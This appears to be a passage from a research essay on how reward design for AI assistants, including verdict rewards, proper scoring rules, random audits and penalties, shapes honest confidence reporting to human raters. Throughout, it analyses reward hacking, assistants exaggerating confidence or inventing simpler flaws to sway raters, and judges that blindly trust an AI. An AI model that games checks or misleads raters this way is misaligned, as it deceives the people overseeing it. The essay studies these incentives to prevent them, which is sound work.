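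A verdict reward, like a test score, is 1 or 0 regardless of confidence, but expressing doubt affects the two differently. A test-taker who answers "I don't know" gives up any chance of the point. An assistant that expresses doubt to a rater with a firm threshold of one half loses nothing as long as the verdict stays the same, but it loses something if the doubt makes the rater less likely to give the better verdict. If the trainer also let the rater answer "can't tell" and gave a reward of 0 for it, the assistant would be in nearly the same position as the test-taker and would do best never to leave a rater undecided.

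The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the behaviour that accuracy scores reward. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

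Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The model scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, where t is a confidence target, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being correct exceeds t. If the model believes it has a 0.7 chance of being correct, its expected score for answering is 0.4 when t is 0.5 and −0.2 when t is 0.75.

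Kalai and colleagues tested how stating the scoring in the question changes the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the scoring wasn't stated, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models tested, which were among the leading models of late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although a score that subtracted a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. But the models still weren't good at judging when to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

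None of this isolates the effect of grading during training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis attributes false answers to both missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate the two empirically. The incentive argument is sound, but it doesn't show how many of a model's false answers the incentive causes.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another received the same reward minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting correct as 1 and incorrect as 0. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with the plain reward and 62.1%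 with the penalty. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the penalty. This is strong evidence for the objection to the impossibility, because a trainer with an answer key can reward both correctness and honest confidence and get both.

The plain reward in that experiment did not depend on confidence, so it could not have rewarded overstatement directly. The untrained model was already overconfident, and the reward did nothing to correct this. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared eight rewards on mathematics problems. In their theory, correctness alone is a proper reward with no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence, yet the model trained on it was the most overconfident. This matters for the rater with a firm threshold, who rewards an honest 0.7 and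 claimed certainty equally, because equal rewards don't mean that honest and exaggerated messages will be equally common after training. However, no rater responded to the confidence the models stated in these experiments, and a rater's reactions could make exaggeration more or less common.

Tan and colleagues also connect confidence targets to scoring rules. They prove that if a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds a target t, then averaging Kalai's scores over every t between 0 and 1, with positive weight on each, gives a strictly proper reward. One choice of weights gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

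Neither paper applies the result to raters, but doing so shows what was wrong with the confidence-matching rater. Suppose that before each verdict the rater draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and says "right" if the reported probability exceeds it. A report of 0.7 then leads to "right" 70% of the time, as before, but the reward can now depend on the threshold. An accepted right answer earns 1 − t, an accepted wrong answer loses t, and a rejected answer earns 0. An assistant that believes its answer is right with probability p expects to earn p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t if the rater accepts. It therefore wants the rater to accept exactly when t is below p, which is what happens if it reports p. At a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.245 on average and claiming certainty earns 0.20. The rater's verdicts are as random as they were under the plain verdict reward, so the change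 in the reward alone makes honesty strictly best.

Later papers have adopted the idea of confidence targets. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The products aren't given this rule, so the scores measure how they behave as sold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, after an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

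Hedges in ordinary prose remain a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge gives a rater some evidence of an error, but its absence gives little reason to trust the answer. These figures can't show whether grading made models write this way.

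### Where there is no answer key

The obvious reply to the objection is that trainers have answer keys for questions people can already settle, while people want help with the others. Damani and colleagues need a correct answer for every training question. Someone who already has that answer has no practical need for the assistant's or the rater's opinion on the question.

This reply is right about the purpose of training, but labelled questions can be harder than it implies. The trainer can know an answer that the rater has no good way of finding. Shu and colleagues, for example, knew who or what had written each text. Damani and colleagues made questions uncertain for the model by removing paragraphs they still had. Old forecasting questions also work if the assistant's training data stops before the event. A trainer can therefore train the assistant to give honest advice in cases where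 the rater depends on it.

Kalai and colleagues note that some questions will stay unanswerable, such as when someone was born if no source lists their birthday. A trainer can mark "nobody knows" as correct only after establishing that nobody does. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model's output in such cases should be "insufficient information" with full confidence or a guess with confidence near zero. Under a reward for correct answers, the choice depends on which of these the trainer marks as correct.

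The case for known answers depends on whether honesty learned on labelled questions carries over to questions nobody can yet settle, such as whether an untried design will hold up. Damani and colleagues found better calibration on unfamiliar subjects, with an error of 0.21 against 0.46 for the plain reward, but they could measure it only because those questions also had known answers. If the trainer instead waits to see how the assistant's advice turns out, the results will come mostly from designs that people chose to build, and the theorem applies again.

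## The case that a verdict reward teaches a recommendation and nothing more

A trainer with an answer key can score the assistant's stated probability, but a plain verdict reward uses the key only to check the rater's verdict. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a hired expert in a similar position. The expert recommends one of several actions and predicts what will happen if the client takes it. The client always follows the recommendation, sees the outcome and pays the expert by a formula both know in advance. The payment can depend on the prediction and the outcome, but not on what another action would have led to.

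Othman and Sandholm's expert also forecasts actions that the client never takes. The expert here forecasts only the recommended action, so the client can test the whole prediction. Even so, if the formula never makes a bad recommendation profitable, it can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and that action's expected value to the client. Applied to raters, this means a reward for correct verdicts could at most teach the assistant to convey the better verdict and its chance of being correct, and the plain verdict reward covers only the verdict.

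### Why the rest of the prediction earns nothing

Applying an ordinary scoring rule to a full prediction can reward an expert for recommending a bad action. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a client pays the expert the quadratic score. The best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a worse action is certain to turn out badly. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, an honest prediction about it scores 0.1 on average, and an honest prediction about the bad action scores 1, so the expert does best by recommending the bad action and predicting with certainty that it will fail.

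The theorem shows that no formula can reward the details without creating this kind of problem. Suppose a company cares only about average profit, and its projects can earn $0, $1 million or $2 million. The safe project always earns $1 million, and the risky one has equal chances of earning $0 and $2 million. An honest expert must expect the same payment for recommending either. If recommending the safe project paid more, it would still pay more after the risky project's chance of success rose very slightly, even though the company would then be better off with the risky one.

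Suppose the expert recommends the risky project but falsely predicts that all three profits are equally likely. This prediction also averages $1 million, and it mixes the two projects' odds, with two thirds of the weight on the risky project and one third on the safe one. Call an honest expert's expected payment K. If the false prediction were true, making it would earn K. K is therefore two thirds of what the prediction earns under the risky project's real odds, plus one third of what it earns when $1 million is certain. Neither amount can exceed K, because honesty earns K in both cases and no lie can earn more. So both equal K, and the expert expects the same payment for the false prediction as for an honest one.

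The argument works for any two predictions with the same average, provided that the average lies strictly between the worst and best outcomes and the false prediction doesn't rule out anything that could happen.

A verdict is either correct or incorrect, so its chance of being correct is the whole prediction, and the theorem's limit excludes no part of it. The limit matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a reviewer merges code on an assistant's advice, and the trainer values working code at 1 and any failure at 0. A reward based on how the merged code performs can't make it strictly best for the assistant to say honestly whether a failure would be a crash or a data leak, unless the reward also sometimes favours recommending the wrong code. If the trainer instead valued a leak at −5, the reward could still elicit only the new average value.

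Facts that come to light whatever the expert recommends are an exception. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the client may privately learn something before acting, and can use the ordinary quadratic score to reward the expert for forecasting it. A trainer with an answer key can likewise reward forecasts of anything the key covers.

### A free share in the rater's accuracy

The simplest payment formula that avoids bad incentives gives the expert a fixed fraction of the client's gain, as if the expert held shares in the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, contrast this with a payment that grows exponentially with the client's gain, under which an expert would sometimes prefer a gamble to a safer project with a higher average gain. They also point out the weakness of fixed shares, which reward choosing a good action but not accurately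 forecasting its outcome.

A verdict reward amounts to a free share in the rater's accuracy. This is an inference, since Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss raters. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* describes the meaning of an action under a scoring rule as the range of beliefs for which that action is best. Under the verdict reward, a recommendation of "right" means only that the assistant assigns "right" a probability above one half.

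The assistant's reasons affect the reward only through the verdict. Suppose the assistant gives a 0.7 chance that a proof is wrong, because step 4 divides by a quantity that might be zero. That objection is hard to follow, so it persuades only 60% of raters to say "wrong", and the average reward is 0.54. An invented but simpler mistake in step 2 persuades 90% of them, and the average reward is 0.66. The invented reason gets a higher reward because it moves more raters to the verdict that is probably correct.

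Raters who check what they read make this harder. If a rater looks at step 2 and finds nothing wrong, the rater may distrust the whole message and accept the proof, which lowers the assistant's expected reward. But checking helps only with claims that raters can verify, and people most need an assistant's help with claims that are hard for them to verify.

Della Penna argues that faithful advice has to represent the adviser's information, and that a calibrated number isn't enough. In one example, an institution hiring a provider to migrate a software system turns each provider's free-form report into a record of separate claims, cited passages and milestone forecasts. It then pays the provider according to outside evidence, such as hidden tests and later audits. A trainer could similarly score the claim about step 4 on its own, but someone would have to find out whether it is true.

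A free share also pays for verdicts that the rater would have reached alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer find a related limit when several experts advise one client. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected value, an expert must expect the same payment for reporting either, even if only one would change the client's mind about the best action. Experts with nothing useful to add may therefore still be paid.

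This matters less in training than in hiring. GRPO, a common training algorithm, generates several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* notes that a group in which every response earns the same reward provides no training signal. So if the rater reaches the correct verdict after each response, the policy learns nothing from that question.

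### Selling shares to reveal confidence

Oesterheld and Conitzer's client sells shares at rising prices to learn the expected value as well as the recommendation. Suppose an assistant can buy any fraction of a share that pays 1 if the verdict is correct. The price per share starts near 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 when the assistant has bought a full share. An assistant that thinks the verdict has a 0.7 chance of being correct values a share at 0.7, so it keeps buying until the price reaches 0.7. It then holds 0.7 of a share, and the client can infer its confidence from the amount it bought.

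Let z be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Buying an amount c costs c²/2 in total, so the reward is cz − c²/2. At a belief of 0.7, reporting honestly (c = 0.7) earns 0.245 on average, and claiming certainty (c = 1) earns 0.20. The rater who draws a random threshold produced the same two averages, because each threshold acts as the price of a share.

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a success and −c² for a failure. These expand to 2c − c² and −c², or 2cz − c² in a single formula, which is twice the reward from the share sale. Doubling the reward doesn't change which report is best.

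| Stated confidence | Reward if the verdict is correct | Reward if it is wrong | Average at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an honest assistant's verdict has probability p of being correct, its average score is p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p². This rises with p, so the assistant also gains by recommending the better verdict. If it believes with probability 0.7 that an answer is right, recommending "wrong" and honestly stating 0.3 earns only 0.09. In the three-answer example, arguing for the hopeless answer C earns 0.0004 under this score, compared with 0.98 under the rescaled quadratic score.

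The two scores differ because they give the assistant different stakes in a correct verdict. The stake is the reward for a correct verdict minus the reward for a wrong one. Under the rescaled quadratic score it is 2c − 1, which is negative when c is below one half, so the assistant earns more when the rater is wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a proper formula can't allow this kind of short-selling, in which an expert profits from the failure of the client's project. Under the asymmetric rule the stake is 2c, which is never negative.

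The guarantee assumes that the rater follows the recommendation whatever confidence the assistant states. A rater who ignores hesitant advice would give the assistant a new reason to exaggerate its confidence. A trainer with an answer key can prevent this by scoring the recommended verdict whether or not the rater adopts it. But the rater then has no effect on the reward, and the assistant learns nothing about explaining its verdict well. If the trainer adds a verdict reward to teach explanation too, a rater who responds to confidence can again give the assistant a reason to exaggerate.

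Scoring an assistant's confidence can also distort what it investigates. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, fixed shares are the only formulas that reward the best recommendation without sometimes making an expert prefer information irrelevant to the decision. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident that an answer is right and has time for one check. The first check has a 40% chance of confirming the answer and otherwise lowers the assistant's confidence to 50%, which leaves expected accuracy at 70%. The second has a 90% chance of raising its confidence to 73% and otherwise lowers it to 43%, which raises expected accuracy to 71.4%. A verdict reward therefore favours the second check, but the asymmetric rule gives the first a higher average score, 0.55 against about 0.51, because it rewards sharper confidence even when the verdicts are no better.

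### What happened when trainers charged for confidence

Damani and colleagues used the same formula for a model that answers questions itself. Their reward, a bonus for correctness minus a squared penalty, is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for an incorrect one.

Their proof also shows why the logarithmic score can't replace the squared one. At any given confidence c, the calibration penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for an incorrect one by more than the bonus for correctness, or the model would earn a higher reward for being wrong. With squared penalties the excess is 1 − 2c, which a bonus of 1 always covers. With logarithmic penalties it is log((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough.

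On mathematics problems, as on the reading questions, the formula reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The error fell from 0.26 under the plain correctness reward to 0.10, and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. On the reading questions, prompting the model trained with the plain reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

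Damani and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the reading questions, stated confidence scored 0.50 for the plainly rewarded model and 0.69 for the penalised model. But the probabilities that the plainly rewarded model assigned to the words of its answers scored 0.72. The model had therefore computed useful information about its own reliability that its stated confidence didn't convey, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the answer. The pattern isn't general, because word probabilities scored only 0.52 in mathematics.

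The penalised model still made mistakes that an ideal forecaster would avoid. On unfamiliar subjects, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

The formula gives an assistant with no confidence very little to learn from. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, points out that the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest reward for an incorrect one are both 0, at a stated confidence of 0. In terms of shares, the assistant has bought none, so it has no stake in being correct. The study tries giving the squared penalty a weight of one third, so that every correct answer earns at least 2/3 and no incorrect one earns more than 0. This is equivalent to giving the assistant two thirds of a share for free and adding one third of the reward from the asymmetric rule.

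The two goals can also conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, the direction of change that raises accuracy points partly against the direction that improves calibration. The small loss of accuracy in Damani and colleagues' work suggests that this conflict can be manageable, but a formula that makes honesty optimal doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum smoothly.

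A model can learn from a price only if the training algorithm preserves the price's effect on the reward. GRPO normally divides each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only two different rewards, this step erases the size of the gap between them, so a wrong answer with a large penalty is treated the same as one with a small penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* identifies this as a reason why an earlier model ignored its prompt's confidence target, which acts as the price of a single share.

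The trainers removed the division and adjusted the rewards to keep large penalties from destabilising training. A small Qwen model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Damani and colleagues had removed the same division in their training.

### Scoring what the rater believes

A trainer could ask the rater for a probability, instead of asking the assistant for a number, and reward the assistant with a strictly proper score of that probability, as Band and colleagues did with simulated readers. This reward makes the rater's belief accurate, but an inaccurate message from the assistant may be the best way to do that.

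Suppose a cautious rater moves only halfway from 0.5 to the probability the assistant reports. If the assistant believes 0.7 and reports it honestly, the rater ends at 0.6 and the quadratic score averages 0.56. If it reports 0.9 instead, the rater ends at 0.7 and the score averages 0.58, the highest possible for that belief. A report of certainty moves the rater only to 0.75, so the assistant maximizes its score by claiming certainty whenever its belief is 0.75 or higher. Someone reading its messages could not tell a belief of 0.8 from one of 0.99.

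If there were a single rater who always reacted this way, a trainer could decode the messages by reading 0.9 as 0.7. This doesn't work with a mixed group. If half the raters halve the message's distance from one half and the rest take it at face value, the best single message is 0.74. The cautious raters then believe 0.62 and the others 0.74, so neither group holds the correct belief of 0.7.

People seem to discount advice in a way that rewards exaggeration. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photo showed, by placing a marker on a scale from one answer to the other. They then saw advice on the same scale and could revise their answers. The advice was presented as an AI's, but it was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.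 Participants changed their answers only about half the time.

The researchers fitted a model of these reactions and used it to adjust the confidence that the advice displayed. They chose the adjustment that gave the participants' predicted final answers the best logarithmic score, without changing which answer the advice favoured. This adjustment made the advice overconfident. In randomised experiments with new participants, the overconfident advice improved accuracy more than the calibrated advice did. Among British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher across two tasks.

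Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the adjusted advice can mislead the user, and they don't recommend it for practical use. Their experiments used the kind of objective that a trainer would use to reward accurate beliefs in raters, and the solution was to exaggerate, although they did not train an assistant. The advice was usually better than the participants' own judgement, so relying on it more was bound to help. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to learn to discount the exaggeration.

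### Accuracy from blind trust

A high rate of correct verdicts doesn't show that the rater understood anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes this argument about research on how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI. It imagines a procedure, OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well on judge accuracy even though the judge provides no oversight.

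One proposed alternative is to measure the agent score difference. An AI argues once for the true answer and once for a false one. The difference is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first case, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0.

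The test used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a quadratic version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. The score was 1.24 when the judge heard no arguments. It fell to between 0.28 and 0.37 when the judge could question a single AI adviser, so talking with one persuasive adviser reduced the advantage of telling the truth. Debates between two AIs produced scores between 1.37 and 1.42. One small judge and one easy set of questions are weak evidence for ranking these methods, but the drop with a single adviser is large.

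The agent score difference measures the incentive under an approval reward, which scores the AI by how far the judge comes to agree with it. Under a verdict reward, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a truthful assistant earns 0.8 on average and a lying one earns 0.4, because the judge resists the lie 40% of the time. Under OpenTrust, the truthful assistant always earns 1 and the liar 0. This blind trust therefore gives an assistant that knows the answer the strongest possible incentive to be truthful, as long as the trainer has the answer key.

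Without an answer key, a rater who reached correct verdicts in training by trusting the assistant cannot tell when it is wrong. At a belief of 0.7, this rater adopts the recommended verdict and is wrong 30% of the time, with no sign of which verdicts to double-check.

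## The case that random audits restore honest reporting

When a reviewer rejects a bug fix, usually nobody learns whether it would have worked, so the trainer can't score what the assistant said about it. But the trainer can pay someone to test a few rejected fixes picked at random. If the trainer weights the scores from those tests correctly, the assistant's average reward is the same as if someone had tested every fix.

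Chen and colleagues developed the method for experts advising a client. The client can make honest reporting about every option strictly best for the experts by giving each option some chance of being chosen.

### Why every option needs a chance

In a market of several experts, a full-support rule is also necessary. Chen and colleagues require that a forecast's expected score not depend on which final forecast the client acts on, and that an honest forecast always have a strictly higher expected score than any other.

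Suppose some final forecast would lead the company choosing between solar and wind to give wind no chance. Then only solar can produce an outcome, and the argument about the shows X and Y applies again. Two experts who agree about solar but disagree about wind expect the same score from any such forecast, so honesty can't be strictly best for both. The contradiction arises whenever a decision rule gives any action zero probability, even if it chooses randomly among the rest.

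The proof that a full-support rule is enough supplies a payment formula. The client takes any strictly proper score and divides it by the probability of the action it took. Let R(a) be the probability of action a, and S(a) the expert's expected score on that action. The expected payment is

Σ R(a) · S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a),

which is what the expert would earn if the client tried every action and scored each forecast separately.

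In the earlier version of the solar and wind example, the last expert knew that solar's chance of a profit was 1/3, not 2/3. An honest report earned nothing, while falsely claiming that wind had no chance earned 2/9. The company could instead pick the better-looking investment with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest report makes wind look better, so the company tries solar only a tenth of the time, but when it does, it multiplies the 2/9 improvement by ten. The honest expert therefore earns 2/9 on average. The lie about wind also earns an average of 2/9 on the solar forecast, but it loses 2(2/5)² = 0.32 on the wind forecast, for a total of about −0.10.

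Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will study those and neglect the others. The teaching assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the chosen question's mark by that chance. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the teaching assistant had marked the whole paper.

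To keep reports honest, the client must sometimes take an action it expects to be bad. It can make such actions as rare as it likes but can't eliminate them, and Chen and colleagues concede that its commitment to take them may not be credible. A company that has just learned that wind will lose money has a strong reason to break its promise to invest in wind one time in ten.

A client with only one expert has a little more freedom, because the expert's own forecast determines the choice. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of exactly 0.5 scores 0.5 whether the action succeeds or fails, so the client can award that score without trying the action. At 0.51 the score depends on the outcome, so the client must give the action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that all such exceptions are isolated, meaning that arbitrarily close to any forecast that lets the client rule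 out an action, there is another that doesn't. They doubt that the exceptions have any practical use.

### Testing rejected answers without accepting them

A trainer can find out whether a rejected fix works by running it in a copy of the program and then deleting the copy, whereas a company has to invest in wind to see how a wind investment turns out. The trainer keeps the rater's verdict and randomises only which cases to check. Chen and colleagues wrote about actions, so applying their formula to checks is an inference, but the algebra is the same when the chance of a check replaces the chance of an action.

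Random audits work only if someone can find out the truth without acting on the answer. A bank can learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan only by lending the money, so a random audit costs the bank as much as Chen and colleagues' random choice.

Suppose a reviewer merges every fix that the assistant reports has more than a 0.5 chance of working. Using a merged fix reveals whether it works. The trainer tests a random 10% of the rejected fixes, multiplies their scores by ten and gives the other rejected fixes 0. If p is the reported chance, the score before any multiplication is the rescaled quadratic, 1 − (1 − p)² if the fix works and 1 − p² if it fails. The table compares this method with giving every rejected fix the best available constant score, 0.75, for an assistant that thinks its fix has a 0.4 chance of working.

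| Reported chance | Reviewer's verdict | Average reward with constant payment | Average reward with 10% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Reject | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| 0.01 | Reject | 0.750 | 0.608 |
| 0.51 | Merge | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The constant reward gave the assistant no reason to distinguish a fix with a 0.4 chance of working from a hopeless one, but with audits, the honest report is strictly best.

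Audits also make the reviewer's threshold irrelevant to a score for stated confidence. If the reviewer merges only above 0.9, an assistant that is 0.7 confident in a fix scores 0.79 on average when it reports 0.7, even though the fix is rejected. Reporting 0.95 gets the fix merged but lowers the average score to about 0.73.

But weighting restores only the score the trainer would have used with a full answer key, faults included. If the trainer uses the plain verdict reward with this reviewer, an honest report of 0.7 still earns 0.3 on average, and a false report of 0.95 still earns 0.7. Audits supply the missing outcomes, but the trainer still has to choose a score that uses them well.

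### What the weights cost

A weighted reward has the right average but is much noisier. Suppose the assistant does the same thing each time, and its rejected fix would always score 1. A trainer who tests every fix gives a reward of 1 each time, while one who tests 10% gives 10 for each tested fix and 0 for the rest. The average is still 1, but the average square is 10, so the variance is 10 − 1² = 9. With 1% audits, the variance is 99.

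The trainer can avoid much of this noise by guessing a score for every rejected case and using the audits only to correct the guesses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of method for measuring AI agents' performance. The estimate stays unbiased even if the guesses are poor, as long as the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities in advance and draws the audits independently.

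The same correction should work for a reward, though that paper deals only with evaluation. The fix with a 0.4 chance of working scores 0.84 if it fails and 0.64 if it works. Plain weighting adds a variance of about 5.3 to its reward. If the trainer first guesses a score of 0.76, the audits add a variance of only about 0.09.

A cruder way to reduce noise is to clip the weights, or cap them at some maximum. Capping the weight at 5 for a 10% audit cuts the variance in the constant-score example from 9 to 2.25. But rejected cases then count for half as much as they should, so the assistant can gain by steering the verdict. An honest report of 0.4 now scores 0.38 on average, while reporting 0.51 to get the fix merged still scores 0.748.

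The bias reverses if the trainer subtracts 1 from every score, so that a perfect forecast earns 0 and errors earn penalties. Clipping then halves the penalties on rejected fixes. An assistant that believes its fix has a 0.6 chance of working scores −0.24 on average if it reports 0.6 and the reviewer merges the fix. If it reports 0.5 instead, the reviewer rejects the fix and the average is −0.125.

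A training algorithm can produce a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks with a basic check that the models could game and a stronger check that they could not. They called a response that passed only the basic check a hack. In one design, they audited 28% of the responses that passed the basic check and scaled up the correction for each hack they caught, so a hack that would have scored −0.8 under full checking scored −5.94 instead.

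GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation defeats this correction. In a group of eight, the division keeps any one response's normalised advantage above about −2.5, however large the penalty. It also gives every other response a nearly equal positive advantage, including hacks that the audit missed. Li and colleagues calculate the effect for a group with four hacks and four ordinary failures. On their measure of the total push towards hacks, full checking gives −0.468 and no checking gives +0.468. The weighted audit gives +0.016, which on average is almost no push in either direction.

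Without the division, weighted audits brought hacking below 1% by the end of every run, but the resulting models were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with a biased design. The biased design used about the same number of audits but directed them at groups in which few responses had passed the initial check. Checking every response gave accuracy within about two points of the biased design, so the loss came from the noise and from how the trainers allocated the audits, not from aiming for the average reward from full checking. The models had only 3 billion parameters and trained for 40 steps, but this is good evidence that an unbiased reward can be a worse training signal than a slightly biased one.

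### Audits that only punish

A trainer can also use audits as tax authorities use inspections, penalizing bad conduct to remove the incentive to lie. The trainer doesn't reweight anything or try to reproduce the average that full checking would give.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, take this approach from the economics of crime. In their model, a solver produces an answer and an auditor decides whether to have it examined. The solver gains something from misbehaving, such as the extra approval that a persuasive wrong answer attracts. Misbehaviour doesn't pay if

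audit rate × penalty > gain from misbehaving,

where the penalty is the difference between the solver's rewards after a good and a bad finding. With a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, the trainer must audit more than 20% of answers.

Agarwal and colleagues then allow for mistakes. The solver may try to answer correctly and fail, or try to mislead and happen to be right. If either occurs with probability ε, choosing to behave well raises the chance of a correct answer by only 1 − 2ε. The judge who examines the answer may also err, so what counts is how much more often the judge condemns wrong answers than right ones. The condition becomes

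audit rate × (1 − 2ε) × (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty > gain.

Suppose ε is 0.1, and the judge condemns 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Behaving well then lowers the chance of condemnation by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for each audited answer. To deter a gain of 0.2, the audit rate must exceed 0.2/0.48, or about 42%. If the judge condemned 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, auditing every answer would deter only gains below 0.16.

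A simple penalty works better against definite offences, such as rigging a test, than against overconfidence, because an audit can reveal whether an answer is right but not what the assistant believed. With the confidence-matching rater, an assistant that believes its answer is right with probability 0.7 gains 0.12 by claiming certainty. If the trainer imposes a penalty of 1 for claims of certainty that prove wrong, an audited assistant faces it only 30% of the time, so deterrence needs an audit rate above 40%. The assistant can then claim 0.99 instead, which gains almost as much and carries no penalty. To close this gap, the trainer needs a penalty that rises smoothly with the stated confidence, which a proper score provides.

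The deterrence condition implies that a trainer can save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely, because only the audit rate times the fine matters. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* with a small Qwen model trained on the scores of a cheap reward model. Their audits replaced the cheap score with a better one and fined responses that the cheap model had greatly overrated. They varied the audit rate while keeping the rate times the fine constant, then had other models judge the trained model's answers against those it gave before this training.

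| Audit rate | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe audits barely helped. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily fined responses dominated each update. A higher audit rate also puts more of the better scores into training, which could help even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, they found that audits without fines raised the share of wins by only 1.4 points. They did not test this at 20%, so the better scores may explain more of the gain there.

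### When the auditor is also learning

Deterrence depends on someone continuing to audit. If the auditor is a model in training, its reward for auditing falls as the solver becomes more honest, because there is less dishonesty to catch.

Suppose the auditor gets a reward of 1 for catching a bad answer and loses 0.5 for challenging a good one, with 0.1 deducted for every audit. If a share a of answers is good, the average reward per audit is (1 − a) − 0.5a − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.5a. Once more than 60% of answers are good, this average is negative, so training makes audits rarer and misbehaviour is rewarded again.

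With the earlier gain of 0.2 and penalty of 1, the two incentives balance when 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 20% of all answers. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate at the balance point but leaves the share of good answers at 60%, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. This result is not a firm prediction, because learning systems can circle the balance point without settling there. Agarwal and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which offenders responded to penalties more strongly than the theory predicts.

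Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as solver and one as auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had produced good results on held-out problems. The table shows what the researchers call the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver attempted a problem and got it wrong.

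| Training | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

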